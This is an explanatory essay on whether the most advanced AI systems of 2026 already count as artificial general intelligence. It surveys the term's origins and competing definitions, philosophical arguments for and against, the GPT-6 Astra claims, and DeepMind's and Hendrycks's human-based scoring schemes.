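# Is today's most advanced AI already AGI, and how much does the answer matter for preparation?

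## What do AGI, proto-AGI and narrow AI mean?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI with roughly human-level ability across a wide range of tasks. People disagree about which tasks count, how high the human level is and how to measure either. The argument over whether AGI already exists grew louder in September 2026. On 3 September, OpenAI released a model named GPT-6 Astra and suggested that AGI had arrived or was about to, as Musser (2026) recounts in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, declared that "AGI has arrived". OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally thought "we're there". Whether they were right depends largely on what they meant by AGI, but *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (AGI Society, 2026) points out that neither man named a definition or a test.

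### Models, harnesses and agents

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Today's frontier models grew out of large language models, programs that developers train on enormous quantities of text. In training, the model repeatedly predicts the next word of a passage, and after each round an algorithm adjusts its parameters (the internal numbers that determine its output) to make the right word slightly more likely. Predicting text well takes more than grammar, so a model that gets good at it has also absorbed a great deal about the world the text describes. Developers then train the model further, typically on examples of good answers and by rewarding outputs that people or automatic checks rate highly. According to *AGI*, an overview by METR, a research organisation that tests what AI models can do, much of the improvement in recent years came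 from using more computing power, data and parameters, and some came from better algorithms.

A model by itself only turns an input into an output. To get work done, it needs a harness, the software around a model that gives it memory, tools and a way to act. Suppose someone asks an AI system to fix a faulty program. The harness sends the model the request and a list of available tools. The model produces a command, such as one to open a file. The harness runs the command and returns the result as new input, and the model produces the next command. This repeats until the model signals that the job is done or the harness stops it. An agent is an AI system that works this way, pursuing a goal through many steps and acting on its surroundings.

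People disagree about how much of an agent's ability comes from the model and how much from the harness. One speaker at the World Science Festival argued that most of the progress of the last couple of years has come from the harness, and that the harness is old-fashioned programming, such as loops, conditionals and a Python interpreter. The harness can change a test score substantially. On ARC-AGI-3, a test in which an agent has to work out unfamiliar games without instructions, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the testers' standard harness. It scored 99.9% with an adapter that preserved the model's reasoning from one request to the next, the AGI Society reports. The adapter added no reasoning from elsewhere, so this is weak support for the idea that the harness supplies the reasoning. But the result does show that a test score measures a model and a harness together, so "is this model AGI?"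 is a slightly different question from "is this agent AGI?"

### Where the term came from

The earliest known use of "artificial general intelligence" is in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a paper that Mark Gubrud, then at the University of Maryland, wrote for a 1997 conference on molecular nanotechnology. Gubrud feared that self-replicating factories or advanced AI, and especially the two together, would let countries build weapons so fast that rivals would feel pressed to strike first. He argued that people had held back the Cold War arms race because they tire, make mistakes, go home at night and resist being herded into senseless wars. Machines that could replace them, he thought, would remove that limit.

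Gubrud defined AGI as systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", can reason with general knowledge, and can substitute for a human mind almost anywhere a factory or an army would otherwise need one. They did not have to be conscious or built like a brain. He also expected real systems to evolve "through varied and unexpected forms, bypassing human equivalence", which describes fairly well what engineers later built.

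Hardly anyone adopted the phrase, and a second group later came up with it independently. In about 2002 the AI researchers Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on machines with broad abilities at the human level and beyond. Their working title was "Real AI", which Goertzel knew would annoy people. He writes in *Who coined the term “AGI”?* that he emailed friends for something better, and Shane Legg, a former employee who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, suggested "artificial general intelligence". Goertzel "didn't love it tremendously" but liked the alternatives less. "Strong AI", which the futurist Ray Kurzweil favoured, already had a meaning in philosophy, as a claim about whether machines can have minds. It also implied that everything else was "weak AI", which was an odd label for a chess program like Deep Blue. Goertzel learned of Gubrud's paper only some years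 later.

Goertzel and Pennachin wanted a name for a small and unfashionable line of research, which they defined by contrast with mainstream AI. In the preface to *Artificial General Intelligence* (2007), they called the mainstream "narrow AI", meaning programs for specific tasks such as playing chess, diagnosing diseases or driving cars. They acknowledged in the opening chapter, *Contemporary Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*, that some of these programs were extremely successful. But they complained that the field had programs that were good at chess or at proving theorems in a particular logic, and "none good at logical-mathematical reasoning in general". They also doubted the common assumption that solving narrow problems one by one would eventually produce a general intelligence.

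### Breadth and level

"Narrow" therefore describes the range of things a system can do, not how well it does them, and a lot of confusion about AGI comes from conflating the two. A pocket calculator is superhuman at arithmetic but narrow. The first large language models were barely articulate but general, since a user could put almost any request into words and get some sort of attempt. *Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Khan, 2026) adds the example of search engines, which have recalled more facts than any human for at least a decade without anybody describing them as AGI.

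Someone who cares only about breadth can reasonably say that AGI arrived with the early language models. Others reserve the term for systems that beat people at nearly everything, which is closer to superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human performance in nearly all cognitive domains. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, told Musser that many people who now say "AGI" mean superintelligence or are asking whether the machine is conscious. The pioneers of the 1990s and 2000s distinguished AGI from superintelligence, expecting general machines to surpass people at a later step. Goertzel regards the human level as "an arbitrary point" along the way.

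Neither generality nor level has a natural maximum or a clear point that counts as "human". Goertzel concedes that "general" is a problematic word, because every real system, including a person, is better at some kinds of problem than others. Pennachin and Goertzel note that most of us estimate probabilities badly in the abstract but much better when the same problem is presented as a familiar social situation. On level, Fletcher and Khan ask which human a developer means when claiming to match one. It could be the best person at each task, a person picked at random, or an average over humanity, and the first is a far higher standard than the others.

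It is also hard to assign a system a single "level" because its abilities can be uneven. Researchers call this jaggedness, meaning that a system is superhuman at some tasks and weak at others that people find easy. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model of that year, using tests adapted from those that psychologists give to people. GPT-5 earned full marks for mathematics and zero for storing new long-term memories, whereas a person who can do calculus can ordinarily also remember the gist of a story a week after hearing it. The result is now more than a year old and is not evidence about the models of late 2026, but it shows why a single average can mislead. A middling overall score might come from a system that is middling at everything or from one that is excellent at half the tasks and hopeless at the rest, and the two would be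 useful and dangerous in quite different ways.

### Four kinds of definition

Most definitions of AGI belong to one of four families, which differ in what they take intelligence to be for.

Economic definitions judge a system by the work it can do. OpenAI's 2018 charter defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". A system could meet this definition even if its design resembled nothing in nature and it learned nothing after release. OpenAI's wording does not specify whether "most" refers to the number of jobs or their monetary value, or whether physical labour is included, and the answers greatly affect how hard the definition is to meet. METR, for its own purposes, restricts AGI to non-physical work, but sets the standard at expert level and includes complex projects that last for months.

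Fletcher and Khan describe a test of the economic idea that Ben Mann, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, has proposed. An AI agent does a job without revealing that it is an AI, and passes if the employer decides to hire it. Mann would say that "transformative AI", a term he prefers to AGI, has arrived once AI can pass for half of all jobs, weighted by the money involved. Being worth hiring is a lower bar than outperforming people, so AI could meet the two economic tests at different times. Others use profit as the measure, as in the $100 billion threshold that Microsoft and OpenAI reportedly agreed on. OpenAI may be losing interest in the concept of AGI. The principles that its chief executive, Sam Altman, published in 2026 focus less on a future AGI and more on present problems than the charter did, according to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026).

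Cognitive definitions compare a machine with a mind instead of a workforce. Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as a system able to "match or exceed the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult", so it needs both breadth and skill. They divide the adult's abilities into ten areas, including reasoning, memory, vision and hearing. A system must match the adult in all ten, and excelling in one area can't make up for a weakness in another. They leave out motor skills. They also leave out specialised professional know-how, because they want to describe "human-level AI, not economy-level AI". This makes their standard lower than the economic one in an important respect, since a machine could match a well-educated adult without being able to do most of the jobs in an economy, which no single adult can do.

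François Chollet, the AI researcher behind the ARC-AGI tests, thinks intelligence should be judged by how efficiently a system learns new skills, not by a list of tasks it can do. jasmi.news, in *agi (disambiguation)*, quotes his definition of a system's intelligence as "a measure of its skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks". The measure is "with respect to priors, experience, and generalization difficulty". Priors are what the system has built in, experience is how much practice it gets, and generalisation difficulty is how far new situations differ from the ones it practised on. If two programs start with the same built-in knowledge and reach the same score at a new game, one after fifty rounds and the other after fifty million, Chollet would call the first far more intelligent.

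His reason is that a developer can reach almost any score on a known task with enough data or tuning, and the score is then weak evidence of how the system would handle a task that nobody foresaw. Strictly, Chollet's sentence defines intelligence, not AGI. A definition of AGI needs a further condition, roughly that the system would learn unfamiliar tasks about as efficiently as people do. Joscha Bach, another AGI pioneer, applies a similar standard when he tells Musser that a truly intelligent system should not need to devour the entire internet. Of the four families, only this one counts the amount of training against a system.

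Goertzel and Pennachin gave the oldest of the four definitions when they introduced the term in the 2007 book they edited. They used AGI to mean systems that have "a reasonable degree of self-understanding and autonomous self-control", can solve complex problems of many kinds in many contexts, and can learn to solve problems that were unknown to them when they were built. The requirements about solving and learning problems overlap with Chollet's definition. The requirement for self-understanding and self-control is different in kind, because it concerns how the system is organised inside. In their opening chapter, they went further and imagined software "with its own thoughts, worries, feelings, strengths, weaknesses and predispositions". By this standard, a tool that could do every job in the world would not be AGI if it had no understanding of itself and no direction of its own.

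It is also the hardest standard to apply. The editors offered it "loosely speaking" and gave no test for a reasonable degree of self-understanding. Legg himself soon adopted a different definition with Marcus Hutter, in which intelligence is an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They set no conditions on the agent's inner life because, as jasmi.news explains, machines might not share people's particular mental processes. Gubrud had taken much the same view in 1997. OpenAI's charter still uses the word "autonomous", but there it seems to mean working without supervision, which is a much weaker requirement than self-control.

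A system can easily meet one kind of definition and fail another. Suppose a system does most office and laboratory work better than people do, but needed billions of pages of text to learn how and forgets each assignment when it ends. It would probably qualify as AGI on an economic definition that covers only non-physical work. It would fail the cognitive definition because it lacks lasting memory, and it would fall short on Chollet's because it needed so much text to learn. A program that masters any new puzzle as quickly as a bright child, but knows no law, medicine or accounting, would meet most of Chollet's definition. It would fail the economic one because employers could not yet use it.

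### Proto-AGI

"Proto-AGI" is an informal label with no standard definition. Here it means a system that is general in range but lacks some abilities that full AGI is thought to need. Which abilities those are depends on the definition of AGI. Someone who shares Chollet's view will look for efficient learning, while someone who thinks in economic terms will look for jobs that the system still cannot do. The nearest thing to an official equivalent is "Emerging AGI", the lowest of five levels in a Google DeepMind scheme. METR summarises this level as matching unskilled people at non-physical tasks. The two labels differ because "Emerging" means a low level of performance across tasks, whereas a proto-AGI may be far better than any human at much of what it does and still lack a necessary ability.

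## What is the case that AGI already exists?

The most careful argument that today's systems are AGI, rather than proto-AGI, appeared in February 2026, seven months before GPT-6 Astra. *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026) answers yes and calls the evidence clear. Its four authors, who come from philosophy, computer science, linguistics and data science, wrote it as an invited Comment for the journal *Nature*. It drew many replies, mostly from philosophers and often hostile.

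### The argument from behaviour

Chen and colleagues informally define a generally intelligent system as one that can do "almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do". This requires both breadth (ability in several domains, such as mathematics, language, science and practical reasoning) and depth (strong performance in each). To settle how much is enough, they point to people as a clear case of general intelligence and pocket calculators as a clear case of its absence.

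1. Human beings have general intelligence.
2. They have it even though nobody is free of error or master of every field, so general intelligence cannot require perfection or universal mastery. Nor does it require a human brain or a human way of thinking.
3. We credit other people with general intelligence by inference to the best explanation, which means accepting whichever hypothesis best accounts for what we observe. We hear people talk and see them solve problems, and we do not look inside their heads.
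4. It would be unfair to demand more evidence of a machine than we demand of a person.
5. Current language models talk and solve problems, across many domains, at least as well as people whose general intelligence nobody doubts.
6. The best explanation is therefore that the models have general intelligence too.

Few readers will dispute that humans have general intelligence, but the claim is more contestable than it looks. Chen and colleagues mention the view that no one has it, including humans, and set it aside as too far removed from most discussion of AI. Kenny Easwaran, commenting on *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* at the philosophy news site Daily Nous, identifies the claim that humans have it as the important step. Chen and colleagues think Alan Turing, the computing pioneer whose 1950 paper they build on, would have agreed with them. Easwaran is not convinced, and notes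 that Turing asks whether machines can think and barely uses the word "intelligence" after the paper's title.

The second premise is meant to separate AGI from superintelligence. Chen complained to Erika Johnson, who wrote about the Comment for the authors' university, that people often confuse the two and then expect a machine to do what no individual can. The complaint is fair. Most of the serious criticism is of the third and fourth premises, which extend the way we judge one another to machines.

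### How much evidence is enough

Chen and colleagues concede that any exact threshold for general intelligence would be arbitrary. They instead propose three increasingly demanding levels, and treat the case for general intelligence as stronger with each level a system reaches. The lowest, the Turing-test level, requires basic literacy and adequate conversation. The expert level requires gold-medal performance at international olympiads, PhD-level problem-solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The superhuman level requires revolutionary scientific breakthroughs. In February they judged that the best language models had reached the first two levels, and that the third was unnecessary because hardly any human reaches it either.

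AI's ability to hold a conversation has been tested experimentally. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* describes the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges text messages with an unseen person and an unseen machine and has to decide which is the human. In March 2025, researchers at the University of California San Diego, a different group from the one that wrote the Comment, reported that judges in such a test took GPT-4.5, then a recent OpenAI model, for the human 73% of the time. The conversations lasted five minutes, and the researchers had instructed the model to play a human character.

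A perfect imitation would score 50% in a contest between two candidates, because the judge could only guess. Judges chose the machine over an actual person 73% of the time. That is impressive, but a machine can't be more human than a person, so the part of the score above 50% must reflect what judges expect a person to sound like, and it is little evidence of intelligence. The experiment does show that a short chat no longer separates people from machines, which is enough for the lowest level.

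The expert level is harder to assess because it combines Olympiad medals and PhD-level problems, which are marked, with "competent practical reasoning", which is not. Sceptics take their examples from practical reasoning. One contributor to Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026), a discussion on a philosophy blog, cites a test in which the statistician Gary Smith asked models to draw a possum and label its body parts. The models of early 2026 drew a good possum but placed the labels more or less at random, with "ear" pointing to a foot. Another contributor attributed this to engineering, since developers had often trained the vision components separately and joined them on afterwards, and expected the fault to disappear within one to three years. Any child who knows what a dog's ear is can find a possum's, so even if the fault is fixed, the test shows that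 high marks in difficult subjects are not enough to establish breadth.

A candidate for the top level has since appeared as well. The AGI Society reports that in September 2026 OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a famous question about the equations that govern moving fluids. An internal model had produced the proof, and OpenAI then used Astra to formalise and verify it. Independent experts had not yet scrutinised it when the Society wrote. Even a correct proof would fall well short of a record of breakthroughs across the sciences, but Chen and colleagues did not claim a discovery of this kind, and their case did not need one.

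### Objections the authors answer

The Comment answers ten objections. It answers most of them by pointing to a person, real or imagined, who has the shortcoming in question, and asking whether we would deny that person intelligence.

One objection to the claim that AGI already exists is that language models hallucinate, meaning they confidently state falsehoods. Chen and colleagues reply that hallucination is becoming rarer, and that people also have false memories, biases and illusions, which they assert just as confidently. Elisa Freschi objects on Daily Nous that the models' mistakes are of a completely different type from human ones. Another commenter there adds that a philosophy professor can say roughly where her knowledge ends, and her errors will probably cluster there, whereas a model's errors are unpredictable. Both points are reasons to be cautious about relying on a model, but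 neither shows that something which makes strange mistakes cannot be intelligent, so Chen and colleagues' answer holds on that narrow question.

Their answer about learning is weaker. A child picks up a concept from a few examples, while a language model needs an enormous amount of text. The authors reply that someone who takes ten years to master chess plays just as well as someone who gets equally good in one. That answer is enough if intelligence means what a system can do once it has finished learning, but not if it means, as François Chollet argues, how efficiently a system acquires new skills. Two chess masters of equal strength may also do very differently if the rules change, and the one who learned in a year would probably do better.

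Critics also say that general intelligence requires agency. Chen and colleagues accept that the models of early 2026 did not form independent goals and typically acted only when a user set them a task. They compare the models to the Oracle of Delphi, which answered questions but never started a conversation, and conclude that intelligence does not need autonomy. Will Conner, also on Daily Nous, thinks they reach this conclusion far too quickly. Conner argues it is at least plausible that a *generally* intelligent system must be able to form new goals in new situations and adapt as it pursues them. The oracle example shows that something could be intelligent without this ability, but leaves open whether it would be generally intelligent. Conner has the stronger argument. Deciding what is worth doing is a large part of what people use their minds for, so a definition that covers almost all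 human cognitive tasks can't easily leave it out. Goertzel and Pennachin's original definition explicitly required "autonomous self-control".

The authors argue that intelligence does not require a body. They point out that we would call an alien intelligent even if we knew it only by radio, and that the physicist Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech. They think that requiring a body shows a bias towards humans. Daniel Story notes that the authors themselves defined general intelligence by the tasks that humans can do, some of which involve moving about and handling things, and then complained of bias when critics held them to that definition. They could fix this by leaving motor skills out of the definition, as Hendrycks and colleagues did in theirs, but their conclusion would then cover a smaller range of abilities than the phrase "human-level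 intelligence" suggests.

### Is behaviour enough?

*AI and the human mind* (Vannacci, 2026), a reply published in *Nature*, rejects the idea that people and language models are comparable black boxes. Nobody fully understands how a human mind produces what it does, so when we call people intelligent, we have no competing explanation. But engineers designed language models and know their operating principle, which is the statistical prediction of the next token (a word or part of a word). Vannacci thinks this mechanism is enough to explain what the models do, without attributing intelligence to them. AGI remains possible in principle, but establishing it would require finding behaviour that the known mechanism cannot fully account for.

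Probably nothing made of matter could pass that test. People would still be intelligent if neuroscientists traced every step by which neurons produce speech, because explaining how an ability works does not show that it is absent. The reply also overstates what engineers know. Developers train a model to predict the next token, but this does not tell them what procedures the model learns in order to do it well. Leon Bergen, who co-wrote the Comment, concedes in Johnson's account that "we do not understand why we were successful". Vannacci's reply therefore fails as an argument that models lack intelligence.

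Its starting point is sound, however, and the philosopher Tim Maudlin makes better use of it on Daily Nous. An inference to the best explanation has to take in everything we know, including where a piece of behaviour came from. Maudlin compares it to shopping for fruit. A glance is normally enough to tell that an apple is real, but it would be foolish to keep relying on a glance if you learned that many people had spent years making convincing imitations and that some might be on the shelf. Language models learned from an immense quantity of human writing, so an intelligent-sounding sentence from a model is weaker evidence of intelligence than the same sentence from a stranger, and it isn't prejudice to treat the two differently.

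Maudlin also thinks that behaviour alone could never settle the matter. A machine that merely looked up good replies in a table of every possible conversation would converse perfectly, but nobody would call it intelligent. The table would have to be larger than the visible universe, which Maudlin regards as irrelevant to the conceptual point. That is right as far as definitions go, since intelligence cannot simply be good output. But size does matter when we draw inferences about actual machines. No real computer could hold the table, so one that converses well must be doing something else, and what that is remains open. Maudlin also says language models prove that an unintelligent system of practicable size can produce generally good answers, but this assumes that the models are unintelligent, which is the point in dispute.

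The fourth premise should therefore be amended to hold people and machines to the same standard, but one that accounts for how each acquired its abilities. The amended argument still supports a conclusion, but a less certain one that depends heavily on how models perform on problems whose answers they could not have absorbed from their training text. On Leiter Reports, one contributor argued that models can only interpolate, meaning fill in between examples they have already seen. Another replied that with data this complex, almost any new input falls outside the old examples, and that researchers who look inside models have found mechanisms for picking up unfamiliar patterns from the prompt. The unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 also bear on whether models can handle new problems.

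In *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*, an essay in Catholic World Report, the philosopher Edward Feser argues that the case for existing AGI assumes what it has to prove. It defines intelligence by "cognitive" tasks, which he calls circular if a cognitive task just means one that takes intelligence. Feser also considers the definition too broad, because a mere simulation of intelligence would satisfy it. He compares it to defining gold as a yellow metal, which would let a miner "prove" that his pyrite is gold. Feser adds that we already know computers can produce only the appearance of thought, because they respond to the physical form of symbols and never to their meaning. He likens this to stage magic, which only looks like real magic however good the show.

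The charge of circularity is easy to answer, because one can list the tasks without using the word "cognitive". The charge about simulation is stronger, but only if Chen and colleagues mean that models grasp meanings as people do. That claim needs an argument, which they do not give. They hold, for instance, that having a model of the world requires only the ability to say what would happen if circumstances were different. Ali Hasan observes on Daily Nous that this view faces a well-known objection from the philosopher John Searle, which the Comment never addresses. In Searle's thought experiment, a person who knows no Chinese follows a rulebook for manipulating Chinese characters and produces sensible replies without understanding any of them.

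The analogy with magic fails if the claim is about ability. A machine that "pretends" to prove a theorem by writing out a valid proof has proved it, whereas a conjuror who pretends to saw an assistant in half has not sawn anyone in half. Most definitions of AGI concern ability in this sense, so Feser's objection does not apply to them. As a reader pointed out beneath the essay, Feser also makes the same mistake he finds in the Comment. He assumes that a process that works on the form of symbols can never amount to understanding, which the other side denies.

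### Is the question well posed?

Some critics would rather not answer yes or no. *Turing cycles*, a blog post about the Comment, calls human-level intelligence a "complicated grab bag of abilities", so the answer is yes in one sense and no in another. *Turing cycles* also points out that the Comment shifts from "general intelligence" to "AGI". The Comment carefully distinguishes general intelligence from superintelligence, but "AGI" makes many readers think of science-fiction androids. A contributor to Leiter Reports asks what exactly is supposed to be intelligent, since it could be GPT-5 as a whole or one conversation with it. The contributor suspects that the boundaries we draw between such things reflect branding more than natural divisions.

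The worry about boundaries can be met in practice by naming the model and the harness and asking about the two together. The "grab bag" complaint is more serious. Chen and colleagues are right that a vague word can have clear cases, since nobody needs an exact definition of "bald" to apply it to a person with no hair. But clear cases help only with things that resemble them. People are a clear case of general intelligence because their abilities tend to come together, and calculators are a clear case of its absence because they have only one ability. A system that solves research problems in mathematics but mislabels a possum resembles neither, so *Turing cycles* is right that a bare "yes" hides most of what one would want to know about it. The complaint does not make the question meaningless, though. A commenter on *AGI is Here*, a forum post from February 2026, borrows the philosopher Toby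 Ord's comparison to hikers climbing into a cloud, who cannot say at which step they entered it but at some point are plainly inside.

That post makes a modest version of the case for AGI. It argues that Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3, both released that month, were "minimum viable AGI" because they could think, plan, achieve goals and meaningfully attempt most tasks that a human can. Attempting most tasks is a much lower standard than doing them well, and several commenters replied that the models were far less competent outside programming. One thought the systems had something like a complete set of skills for coding but struggled elsewhere.

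### Generality through language

In a 2023 essay, Agüera y Arcas and the computer scientist Peter Norvig had already argued that AGI had arrived, because language models could do things that nobody had directly trained them to do. A language model trained to predict text turned out to be able to do many other things, whereas a program trained on chess can only play chess.

Agüera y Arcas has since given Musser a reason why this should happen. He suggests that language is an "AGI-complete" task. In computer science, a problem is "complete" for a class of problems if a method for solving it could be used to solve all the others. Although predicting the next word is in one way as specialised as playing chess, people write about everything, so a system that predicts their writing well enough has to acquire some ability in everything they write about. Users can then ask it for anything they can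 put into words. Where it is weak, it can use language to call on other software, such as a calculator.

Evidence from humans fits this view awkwardly. Musser notes that people who lose the ability to speak or understand words through brain damage may still do mathematics, play chess and compose music, so language and reasoning are separable in humans. Agüera y Arcas answers that language models are built differently and show no clean separation between the two. This reply seems reasonable, because the view concerns what a machine gains by learning language and does not depend on how human brains are organized.

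The argument shows that language models are general in range. It gives little evidence of how well they perform tasks within that range, and the word "complete" goes beyond the evidence because people seldom write some skills down. On Leiter Reports, one commenter describes legal scholars' finding that models decide cases more like law students than like judges. The suggested reason is that the models learned from published opinions, which leave out much of what actually moves a court. This doesn't weaken the case if AGI requires only range, but if it also requires human-level skill, the 2023 essay describes an important step towards AGI.

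### What Brockman and Huang said of Astra

If either of these arguments is right, AGI existed before Astra. The statements of September 2026 presented it as news, although Brockman was vaguer about the date than the headlines were. He ended the press briefing on the model by saying "Welcome to the AGI era", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* reports him saying that "for me personally" the threshold had already been passed. But he left users to decide whether Astra met their own definition. *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler) quotes him calling AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and sums up the answer as "yes-ish". *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Brockman had once expected a single big moment and now thinks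 that AGI came in bits and pieces. He seems to have been most impressed by the model's ability to operate a computer as a person does.

Brockman was vaguer still in an interview recorded before the launch, Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*. He said the model that crosses most people's threshold might be the previous one, Astra or the next. The interviewer suggested that real AGI would have to keep learning continuously. Brockman replied that whether a system stores its memories inside the model or in a notepad is a detail, and that what matters is whether it can learn from you and adapt to your needs. This is the closest he came to a criterion, and he did not say how much learning would be enough or how to measure it.

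Huang was blunter, announcing the arrival of AGI on X on Sunday 6 September in a post congratulating OpenAI. The rest of the post was about the more than 100,000 Nvidia chips on which OpenAI had trained Astra and the 400,000 due to come online next, according to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026). Huang had deleted an earlier version that put the number used at 300,000, according to Fortune (2026). This was his second such declaration of the year. In the first, he cited the popularity of AI agents, according to TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs*. On the same Sunday, OpenAI's chief scientist called for extreme caution and voluntary slowdowns.

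Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the AI industry, replied within hours that Huang had given "no evidence and no definitions", and asked whether Huang had a financial incentive to make the claim, since he sells the chips. The AGI Society likewise found that neither Huang nor Brockman had named a definition or a test. Brockman could have used the economic definition in OpenAI's charter or the looser one that The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026) attributes to the company, "generally smarter than humans", but he did not show that Astra met either. The proposed Navier–Stokes proof came out within days of the two statements and made them sound more plausible. The Society cautions that a stronger model than Astra produced it, and that Astra cannot necessarily do everything OpenAI's systems can do collectively.

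Brockman's incentive does not make his statement false, and he had seen more of the model than almost anyone. Others who tried it had a different impression. Goertzel told Musser that Astra did nothing he could not do himself, only faster, and that it still lacked a creative spark. The consultancy Forrester thought Huang's post sounded more like marketing than measurement, but agreed with a weaker form of its conclusion in *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*. Forrester also criticised Marcus for demanding abilities that look more like superintelligence than AGI.

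## How do today's systems score on human-based measures of general intelligence?

Brockman and Huang offered no test for AGI, but two groups of researchers have proposed measuring it by comparing AI with people. A team at Google DeepMind ranks systems by how they compare with people at a wide range of tasks. Another group, led by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, gives models versions of the tests psychologists give people. Both groups' best-known ratings predate Astra and cover models from 2023 to 2025.

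### DeepMind's Levels of AGI

Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) compared nine existing definitions of AGI, then proposed a scheme called Levels of AGI in *Position*. The scheme rates a system on its performance compared with people and on its generality, or breadth. Performance has five levels above "No AI", and generality is either narrow or general. A general system handles a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills.

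| Level | Standard | Narrow examples | General systems, as rated in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | None |
| 4. Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
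| 5. Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold, Stockfish | None |

Above the lowest level, systems are compared with adults who have the relevant skill. A system's written English, for example, is compared only with that of literate, fluent speakers. This makes the step from Emerging to Competent larger than it looks, because the standard changes from an untrained person to a typical practitioner. A model could explain tax law better than almost everyone and still be well below the median tax lawyer.

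The scheme rates systems by what they can do, so consciousness and humanlike thinking are irrelevant. A system can also reach a level without being deployed. Morris and colleagues judged that the image generator DALL-E 2 was Expert in principle but perhaps only Competent in practice, because most users could not write the prompts needed to get its best results. They put autonomy on a separate scale, since a developer can build a very capable system and still let it act only on request. On this view, a lack of independent goals, which concerned critics of Chen and colleagues, would not by itself rule out AGI.

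Morris and colleagues rate a general system by the level it reaches on most cognitive tasks, though it may do better on some. They thought the leading language models of September 2023 were Competent at short essays and simple coding but Emerging at most other tasks, including mathematics and factual accuracy, so they rated the models "Emerging AGI" overall.

Later writers disagree about what that rating was. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, reports that the scheme rates current systems as "Competent" narrow AI. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, report "Emerging AGI", which is the correct overall rating. The confusion probably arose because the original table lists language models twice, as Emerging AGI and, for the few tasks they did well, as Competent narrow AI.

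The rating also dates from September 2023, although the paper was last revised on 24 September 2025. That revision renames the fourth level, previously "Virtuoso", but keeps the ratings and their stated date. Todd's *Do we already have AGI?* cites the 2025 update as evidence that AI had reached Emerging but not Competent AGI, but the update repeats a judgement made two years earlier. Forrester has announced that "competent AGI" has arrived, but it uses the phrase for a system that works under close supervision in a specific domain, which sounds more like narrow AI on DeepMind's generality axis.

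Nobody can rate a 2026 model rigorously with the scheme alone, because Morris and colleagues proposed no benchmark and left open which tasks it should include. They are also inconsistent about how many tasks a system must pass. They define a level as the required performance on "most" tasks, but when they discuss testing, they expect the share to be very high, though probably below 100%. A model that matched the median skilled adult at 60% of tasks would be a Competent AGI under the definition but not under the stricter testing standard.

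It is easier to show that a system falls short. They write that this only requires finding tasks that people can typically do and the system can't. Todd did this informally when GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 were current, with examples such as organising a contractor to decorate a bathroom. Astra came later, so someone would have to test it on these examples before citing them as evidence that it falls short.

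A two-valued scale of generality also fits such uneven systems poorly. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel objected to it and proposed five levels of breadth instead, according to *Defining AI Agents* (2026). Morris and colleagues' scheme is still useful for sorting claims. They place Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's idea of AGI at Emerging and the definition in OpenAI's charter at Exceptional, so two people who disagree about whether AGI exists may be using standards three levels apart.

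### The AGI score

Hendrycks and colleagues took their list of abilities to test from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human intelligence, which psychologists built over about a century by giving people many different tests and looking at which scores rise and fall together. Tests whose scores move together measure a narrow ability, such as remembering the gist of a story, and narrow abilities are grouped into broad ones, such as long-term memory. The AGI score counts ten broad abilities at 10% each, and a total of 100% would be AGI.

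| Ability | A typical task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens when a glass bottle falls on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the warranty period in a document | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve problems from arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Judge whether a shopper knows that the crisps in a can are mouldy | 0 | 7 |
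| Working memory | Put a list of nonsense words in alphabetical order | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Summarise the end of a novel draft seen yesterday | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses for a pencil; avoid inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Find the way through a maze | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Transcribe a talk; say whether "tref" and "gref" rhyme | 0 | 6 |
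| Speed | Copy text against the clock; draw circles with a mouse | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

Most of these tasks are easy for people, and some contain traps. One asks for Napoleon's key strategy in his South African campaign, which never took place.

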